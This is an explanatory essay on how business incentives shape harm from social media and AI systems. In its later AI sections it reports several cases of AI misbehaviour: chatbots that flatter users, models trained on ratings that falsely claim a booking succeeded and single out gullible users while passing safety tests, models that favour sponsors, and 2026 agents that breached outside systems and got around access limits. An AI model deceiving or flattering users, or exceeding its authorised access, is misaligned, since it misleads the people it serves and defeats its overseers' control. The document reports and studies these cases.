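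This is the best evidence against blaming engagement ranking for all the harm. It supports the rival explanation that complex systems can produce harm nobody intended. People repost what stirs their emotions, and others then follow the accounts they discover through those reposts. Changing who pays for the network would not stop this.

But the simulation has serious limits. Language models are trained on online text, much of it from services that ranked posts by engagement, so they may reproduce the habits that those services rewarded. They may also exaggerate how partisan ordinary people are. The simulated feed was more likely to show posts from strangers if other users had reposted them, so it had a crude form of popularity ranking even without a personalised algorithm. And the simulation measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone came to hate the other side.

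An older experiment with real people supports one part of the result. Lerman describes MusicLab, a website where visitors could listen to and download songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few early successes attracted more attention and came to dominate. Different songs won in different runs, and quality predicted success poorly. A simple popularity list was enough to concentrate attention, but an experiment on music cannot show whether the same process makes people angrier about politics.

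### Services without advertising

Mastodon is a network of thousands of separate servers, many run by volunteers who rely on donations. It has no advertising, and it shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order instead of ranking them by engagement. The lack of advertising removes the incentive that critics blame for compulsive use and outrage, but also the income that pays for moderators. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined about 325,000 posts from the largest servers over two days and found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse. Large companies routinely scan for such images, but many volunteers lack both the software and the time.

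The comparison shows that a non-profit service can fail to prevent a grave harm because it lacks money. It doesn't show that Mastodon is more harmful overall than a commercial service, because people who choose Mastodon differ from people who choose X, and nobody has assigned users to one or the other at random.

Bluesky has no advertisers, but some of its users still write unpleasant posts. Of the 20 million Bluesky posts that Brady's team collected, almost a quarter contained political language and around 6% were toxic, according to MediaCat's *Study*. These figures describe the posts before the researchers' feeds ranked them. They do not show whether Bluesky was better or worse than X, because the team did not measure X in the same way. Many Bluesky users had also come from Twitter and may have brought their habits with them.

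Paid games are a clearer case of compulsive use without advertising. A *loot box* is a virtual package that a player buys without knowing whether it contains, say, a rare weapon or a common hat. In 2017 Electronic Arts put loot boxes into *Star Wars Battlefront II*, which already cost about $60. Players complained so loudly that the company suspended in-game purchases just before release.

In 2018 David Zendle and Paul Cairns reported on a survey of more than 7,000 video game players, in which those with more severe gambling problems tended to spend more on loot boxes. The survey could not show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Either way, the seller earns more from customers who find it hard to stop.

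Harris's yearly subscription would avoid this incentive, but selling loot boxes brings it back. The incentive therefore arises when a company earns more if people lose control, and it can be as strong with direct payment as with advertising.

A ban has not been an easy remedy either. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal. In 2022, Leon Xiao, a researcher on gambling law, checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there and found loot boxes in 82. Sellers still profited from the boxes, and the regulator had done little to enforce the ban.

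## Experiments on users: how large the harm is and why people stay

Changing a feed tests one feature of a service. To learn whether the whole service leaves people worse off, economists have paid some users to stop using it and compared them with users who kept using it.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran an experiment on Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections. They recruited users through advertisements and asked how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate.

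The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, but their political opinions were less polarized. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the control group did and asked for less money to give it up again. The researchers therefore suspected that the amounts people first asked for had overstated what Facebook was worth to them.

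In 2020, a larger team working with Meta repeated the experiment. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. About a quarter received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone experienced leaving. Afterwards both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

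Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. A typical Facebook user would rise from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average effect is comparable to four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy produce an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result could be due to chance, since it missed the study's threshold for significance after adjustment for the 61 outcomes tested.

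Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 when they left Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits what critics of Instagram expected. Heavy users did not benefit measurably more than light users, which is surprising if time on the service causes the harm.

Phone-tracking data from some participants suggest one reason the effects were so small. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and filled all of that time with other apps. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with services such as TikTok and YouTube, which also sell advertising. If these services all do similar harm, the experiment would detect little of it.

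Another weakness is that fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those who refuse to leave for $25 a week may differ from those who agree. Several of the authors worked for Meta, although the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied whole communities. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges at different times over the next two years, so they could compare surveys of students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with surveys at colleges that did not have it yet.

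Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the effect Allcott and colleagues found in 2020. One possible reason is that a whole college received Facebook at once, so the comparison includes any harm to students who did not join and any change in how students treated one another. But the students were younger than the average participant in the 2020 study, and the service was very different.

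The effect was strongest among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and could see online the parties they had missed. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so no software was ranking posts to hold students' attention. The harm therefore seems to have begun before the ranking that critics blame for it. Ranking by engagement may have made it worse later, but people could still compare their lives with others' if a company dropped such ranking.

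### How much use comes from poor self-control

People may regret using a service even if it hardly affects their mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2021) how much of people's use comes from poor self-control. In 2020 they tracked about 2,000 American adults' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid people in one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over about three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still about 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that using these apps is habit-forming.

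Another group received a tool for setting daily time limits that they could not easily lift until the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but they cut their use by about 22 minutes a day. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such a limit, because she could stop when she wanted to.

Together, the two results give a rough estimate of the strength of the temptation. If $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes, then about $1 an hour would reduce it by 22 minutes. The participants who set limits behaved as if temptation had been adding about $1 to the value of each hour.

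This calculation misses part of the problem. The participants underestimated how much they would use the apps in future, so they probably set their limits too loosely. Each time people give in, the habit also grows, making them more likely to give in the next day. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used a model that included both effects and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use. For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, that is about 47 minutes a day.

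The estimate supports the critics' view that much heavy use is an internality, like the impulsive self's scrolling in Kleinberg and his co-authors' model. It also implies that people would choose more than two-thirds of their current use even with full self-control. The exact share depends on the model used for the estimate, and the estimate does not show that the companies' design choices caused the overuse. Some overuse might remain on a service that had no reason to encourage it, just as some people stay up too late reading a novel.

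### A service that its users would pay to abolish

People with good self-control may also keep using a service they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), with American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

Each student first stated how much money she would want to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer would draw an offer at random. If she was selected and the offer was at least as high as her minimum, she would deactivate her account and receive the full offer. Her answer affected whether she got the deal but not how much it paid, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

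In the second step, the students imagined a much larger experiment at their own university. The researchers said they would run it if they could recruit more than two-thirds of the students there. Each student stated how much she would want to be paid to leave if the researchers had also asked all the other participants to leave for pay.

In the third step, one randomly chosen student decided for everybody. She could leave all the accounts active or have all the participants, including herself, deactivate. The researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for leaving, so she did not need to worry about making them worse off. A student who preferred everyone to leave then had to say how much money she would turn down to make that happen.

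| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for leaving when others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Amount non-users would give up for all users to leave | $65 | $39 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to deactivate their account while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $24 to have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own. Overall, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for this. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people choose to use a product although they would be better off if nobody had it.

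The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the service why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, cited by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Fewer cited addiction (11% on Instagram and 33% on TikTok).

A general dislike of technology companies might have produced the same answers, so the researchers put the same questions to 272 students who used map apps, which people can give up without missing social events. On average, these students wanted payment to give up the app even when everyone else would lose it too.

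Several doubts remain about how many people are in the trap. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. The large deactivation never happened, because the researchers did not recruit enough students at any university. The researchers admit that their wording, which suggested the deactivation was likely, came close to deception. Instagram participants thought there was a 45% chance that it would go ahead.

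The results also depended on which question users were asked. Although 60% of TikTok users would have given up money to deactivate it across their campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46% would have given up money and 57% preferred a world without it. The experiment is good evidence that the trap exists, but much weaker evidence of how many people are in it.

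### Why demand can mislead about welfare

Economists usually assume that people benefit from what they choose to buy. The trap shows why this can fail. Let *U* be the value of using a service while others use it, and *N* the value of being without it while others use it. Both are relative to a world where the service does not exist, which counts as zero. Then

Demand for the service = *U* − *N*

Benefit to the user from its existence = *U*

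For the average TikTok user in the experiment, *U* was −$24 and *U* − *N* was $55, so *N* was −$79. This user stayed on TikTok because losing $24 is better than losing $79. Students who did not use TikTok would have given up $65 to have everyone stop using it, so they seem to have felt a similar loss.

A company can therefore increase demand by making the service better, which raises *U*, or by making life without it worse, which lowers *N*. If a new feature left students without TikTok feeling $10 worse off, users would want $65 to leave instead of $55, although the service had not improved. The researchers give the iPhone as an example from another market. It shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which marks out people who have not bought an iPhone. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes University of New South Wales research with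 a similar argument, that platforms can keep people without addicting them as long as leaving is worse than staying.

A company has an incentive to lower *N* whether it earns money from advertising or subscriptions. If TikTok charged its users, it could collect money from students who wish the app did not exist, and it would profit from making non-users feel more excluded. Harris's subscriptions would therefore not free anyone from this trap.

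A voluntary agreement to leave might not last either. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave when the researchers had asked the other participants to leave too, so each student would have been tempted to stay while the others left. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) says its evidence supports a range of taxes and restrictions, especially rules against design features that penalize non-users.

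The students may have been wrong about how bad it would be to leave on their own. In the 2018 and 2020 experiments, people left while most of their friends stayed, and on average they felt slightly better. Perhaps students who depend on TikTok for their social life would have felt worse. But if people overestimate how bad missing out would be, some could benefit from leaving without waiting for anyone else.

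### The dispute over teenagers

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were adults, but the fiercest argument is about children. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argued in *iGen* (2017) that smartphones and social media were a main cause of worsening mental health among American teenagers. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), saying that childhood came to revolve around phones between about 2010 and 2015, which left children with less sleep, poorer concentration and less time with friends.

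Haidt and Twenge's case relies heavily on timing. In a US government survey, the share of high-school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, before falling to 53% in 2023. Teenagers' mental health also worsened in several other English-speaking countries. They add that girls suffered more than boys and use visual services such as Instagram more.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in a *Nature* review of Haidt's book that two trends can rise together without one causing the other. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Any association may arise because unhappy teenagers turn to social media.

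In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski measured the association between digital technology use and wellbeing in surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, for example by choosing different questions to represent wellbeing. Orben and Przybylski ran a very large number of these analyses to avoid picking a convenient one. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and that its negative association with wellbeing was slightly larger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

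Haidt and Twenge objected that this average included boys and mixed social media with television and other screens. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at up to about 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variation, ten times as much as the average did. The two sides disagree more about which comparison matters and whether the association is causal than about the numbers.

Later studies that followed the same children over time have not settled this. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues reported that British girls who used social media more at ages 11 to 13 were slightly less satisfied with their lives a year later. The same was true of boys at 14 and 15, and of both sexes at 19. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues found that among nearly 12,000 American children, increases in social media use came before increases in depressive symptoms, but increases in symptoms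 did not come before increases in use. But Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression.

Allcott and colleagues give a reason to distrust such studies, whichever side they support. They analysed their own data as if they had not run an experiment, first by comparing heavier users with lighter ones and then by following the same people over time. The estimates from both methods differed unpredictably from the experimental result, and some showed an effect in the wrong direction.

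Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations. In the experiment, five extra weeks without Instagram improved the emotional state of people that age by about 17% of that amount. This comparison doesn't show what share of the rise Instagram caused. Growing up with it for ten years, among friends who all use it, could do much more harm than a few weeks away can undo, and other causes might explain most of the trend.

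### Australia's age limit

A ban for a whole age group avoids one problem with paying individuals to leave, because a child's friends lose access at the same time. Australia's ban, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires services including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not fine children or their parents.

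By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government. This shows that companies will turn away young users when a law makes it expensive to keep them, as Pigou's account predicts. The figure does not measure how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and some children got round the age checks.

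Australia's online safety regulator is working with Stanford University researchers on an evaluation that will follow children and their parents for at least two years. Early findings can show whether children changed their habits, but effects on mental health will take longer to establish. The ban started nationwide on the same day, so there is no similar group of Australian children unaffected by it. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but many of them are friends, so the ban may also make social media less attractive to the older group.

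A trial in Bradford, England, co-led by Orben, should give a clearer answer. The researchers plan to randomly assign whole school year groups, with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, either to limits on social media or to their usual use. Most classmates of a pupil assigned to limits will face the same limits, so the trial can test whether restricting a group helps more than restricting one person.

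### What a small average can hide

In the larger studies, Facebook or Instagram worsened adults' mental health by an average of roughly 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations. This harm is real but much smaller than critics often suggest. The average could reflect a small harm to everyone or a large harm to a few people. If leaving Facebook improved the mental health of 6% of users by a full standard deviation and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would still be 0.06 standard deviations. Among 200 million American users, that 6% would be 12 million people with a serious problem.

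The 2020 experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities. Young women on Instagram are the group most likely to be harmed more than others, but people who felt worst at the start did not benefit measurably more. A small average effect is therefore compatible with the jury's finding that Instagram and YouTube seriously harmed K.G.M. The average also leaves out harms that most users never experience, such as blackmail by a stranger.

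Experiments in which individuals leave a platform are least informative about harms to society as a whole. Critics such as Harris argue that social media has destroyed a shared sense of reality. Suppose politicians have become angrier because anger spreads well on Facebook, and newspapers now report whatever people are quarrelling about there. Someone who deactivates their account still votes for those politicians and reads those newspapers, as does everyone in the control group. The experiment would show no difference between the groups even if the harm to both were large.

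Leaving Facebook made people's opinions on political issues less polarized in 2018, but a separate paper on the 2020 experiment found no significant effect. Neither result shows what politics would be like if Facebook had never existed. To find out, researchers would have to compare whole countries or periods, which also differ in many ways besides social media.

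## Commercial pressure in AI development

AI companies compete to release the most capable systems, and they need users to like those systems and someone to pay for them. Critics predict that the competition will make companies careless about safety, and that the need to please users and advertisers will make AI systems less honest.

### The race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the first prediction mathematically nine years before ChatGPT appeared. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster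 with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Suppose they have all chosen the same safety level, and one of them considers lowering its own slightly. Each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

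*se*/μ = 1/*n*

Risk of disaster = 1 − *s* = 1 − μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less. Information can also make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. In the first row, the risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five if each team learns its own capability. AI companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, so they have a fair idea of who is ahead.

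The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for a real company. The model also doesn't require a profit motive, so two governments, or two charities that distrust each other, could race in the same way. Profit makes the race worse if it attracts more teams or increases the enmity between them. For example, a company might consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if either would bankrupt it.

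One reply is that customers and insurers punish unsafe products. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, makes the related point that a team's AI must be somewhat safe to be effective in the real world.

Adding a penalty for disaster to the model greatly reduces the risk. Suppose a team that causes a disaster gets −1, losing as much as success would have earned it, while the other teams still get 0. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 30% with five.

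But this reply depends on somebody being able to impose the penalty, so it is strongest for everyday faults and weakest for the disasters that the race model is about. If an AI assistant deletes a customer's files, the company may lose that customer the next day. If an AI system causes more harm than the company could ever pay for, Shavell's argument applies, and the threat of paying damages deters the company much less.

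### When users reward flattery

Customers can also reward a fault in a product, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a chatbot's answers and adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

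According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks that the new score and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It completed the release on a Friday, began correcting the model's behaviour on the Sunday and started restoring the previous version on the Monday. It later promised that doubts like those of the expert testers could block a release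 even when test results and user feedback are good.

A thumbs-up is only a proxy for a good answer, so this is the kind of failure that Kleinberg and his co-authors' model describes. ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time and earned most of its money from subscriptions, so the absence of advertising did not prevent the problem. Commercial pressure may have mattered more when OpenAI decided to release the update and had to choose whether to act on its users' approval or its testers' unease. But this is a guess, because OpenAI's account does not discuss revenue or competitors.

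OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's flattery within days, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding posts that drew angry-face reactions. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, and many posted examples online. This fits economic theory, which predicts that companies deal sooner with harms their own customers can see. But customers don't always want such a fault corrected. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users missed its warmth that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

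In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown that training on user approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error they could not see. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, violence or theft, who gave good ratings if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

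The chatbot also learned to tell which users would reward bad advice. When only 2% of the simulated users would, it gave them bad advice and behaved properly with the other 98%. The users' descriptions hinted at who was gullible or overdependent, but the same thing happened without those hints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. As in the Facebook experiments, an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

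Two remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to stop the bad advice, even though the chatbot's test scores improved. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot started discouraging users from booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

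The experiment used small models that are now old, and only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such users, but not how common they are. Still, companies have a commercial reason to train on users' ratings, because users supply them for free. Paid raters are safer in one respect, since the model usually has no information about them and cannot adapt its answers to their individual weaknesses.

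### Competing for simulated customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes models less truthful. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote competing versions of sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, who chose the versions they preferred.

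The researchers then trained each model on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on what the audience had thought of both. Each trained model competed against its original version on new products, candidates and stories. Another language model checked the texts for harmful content. The table gives some results for the variant that used the audience's thoughts.

| Market and model | Contests won after training | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
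|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

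Although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful, one of the trained models described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. For sales and elections, these pairs combine the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The percentages also describe changes in small numbers, so a 14% rise in misleading sales pitches meant about three more in every 1,000.

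El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. Training again made the models win more often, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose by nearly a fifth on average. But disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The link between winning and harm therefore depends on the audience.

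Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive. It does not show that real customers would go on rewarding false claims, because nobody in the test bought a product and discovered that it wasn't silicone. A real shop would face returns, bad reviews and perhaps a fine. Such penalties make testing milk worthwhile for a dairy, but the simulated market had none.

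Companies can also block customers from using their models in this way. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training models to sell products or attract attention.

### How assistants earn their money

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT, much as Schneier and Sanders had predicted. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier objected to advertising in ChatGPT and warned of a dystopian future in which it told people what to buy.

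ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February. They are labeled and appear below its answers for people who use the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan, but not for those on more expensive plans. OpenAI promised that advertising would not influence the answers, and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers or show advertisements beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said that during the test it would not show them to users it believed to be under 18.

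OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reports that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a later count of more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an advertisement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*.

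At the end of August, advertising supplied only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue, or roughly $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users, compared with $96 from a subscriber to its Go plan. OpenAI argues that advertising helps keep a free version available. That is a real benefit if only about 5% of users pay, as one estimate from early 2025 suggested.

Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares several services and finds that most keep clearly labelled advertisements separate from the answers. Google also places some within AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates. Anthropic keeps its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, and mocked OpenAI's decision in its first Super Bowl campaign, as insider.gr's *OpenAI* recounts.

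Anthropic has grown while refusing advertisements. Asianet Newsable reports that it earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, so it gives up less income by refusing advertisements than would a company with a billion users, most of whom don't pay. The refusal also sets its product apart from ChatGPT, and the company may have refused for that reason as well as on principle.

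Subscriptions give an AI company somewhat different incentives from those of a social network. Every answer uses computing power that the company has to pay for, so a subscriber who chats all night may cost it more than she pays. But the company still wants her to renew, and might try to keep her by making the chatbot flatter her or by making it hard to move her conversations elsewhere.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer of an assistant that people rely on for months owes them a duty of loyalty, much as a trustee does. On this view, a developer has a conflict of interest whenever measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape the assistant's behaviour, even if no user comes to harm. That could happen under advertising or subscriptions, so Lange's proposal applies to the use of these measures as well as to the business model.

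### Whether sponsors change the answers

OpenAI's promise to keep advertising separate from answers matters because language models will favour a sponsor if their operator asks them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested how 23 models handled conflicts between users and sponsors. When the operator's instructions gently encouraged sponsored products, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

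*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and looked for ways users could protect themselves. A short request for a table greatly reduced sponsored recommendations. The most effective remedy reduced them by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. But a user who trusts the assistant has no reason to make such a request.

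*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment on the general quality of answers, found that instructing models to include advertisements in their answers lowered their scores on some standard tests by roughly 2%. The loss is small, and the models tested are now old.

None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT's answers have become worse since February, because in each one the researchers told the models to promote something. No independent study seems to have compared ChatGPT's answers before and after advertising began. Schneier and Sanders correctly predicted the pressure to advertise, but no one has yet measured the harm they feared most, that companies would pay to influence the answers.

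The history of newspapers gives one reason for optimism. OpenAI has more than 100,000 advertisers, so it can risk annoying any one of them, as a newspaper with many advertisers can. This protects users against favours to a particular company, but not against changes that would benefit all advertisers, such as making ChatGPT slightly more likely to recommend buying something when a user could borrow it or do without.

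OpenAI's system for choosing advertisements could create such an incentive even if advertisements stay separate from answers. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages, then holds an auction among advertisers. Conversations that reveal a wish to buy are worth more to OpenAI, so it would earn more if ChatGPT encouraged them. OpenAI has also said it will look for "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. Researchers could test whether the incentive affects ChatGPT's answers by asking the free and paid versions the same questions and counting how often each suggests a purchase.

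### Promises and pauses in 2026

The race model predicts that developers will take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, and Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits this prediction. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its new policy dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy closely resembles the leading team's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where that team takes precautions in proportion to its lead when all teams know one another's capabilities.

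A reasonable defence of the change is that if one company stops alone and a less careful one overtakes it, the pause may make a disaster more likely. But the same argument gives every company, including the careless ones, a reason to continue.

Events in the summer fit the model less well. In July, OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

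On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need rivals to agree, but Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down.

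Later that month OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

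Both companies slowed some of their work but kept competing and selling new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after saying it was the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity, though it restricted access to the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

### When caution pays

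Each week that the companies paused training gave rivals time to catch up. The pauses are therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that companies in a race always put speed first. They are much weaker evidence that the companies would protect the public if doing so were bad for business, because in these cases caution also had commercial advantages.

Hugging Face could identify its attacker and sue. OpenAI was large enough to pay damages and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had its own reasons to prevent an accident. By September it also faced a Senate inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. Liability and reputation should make a profit-seeking company careful under these conditions.

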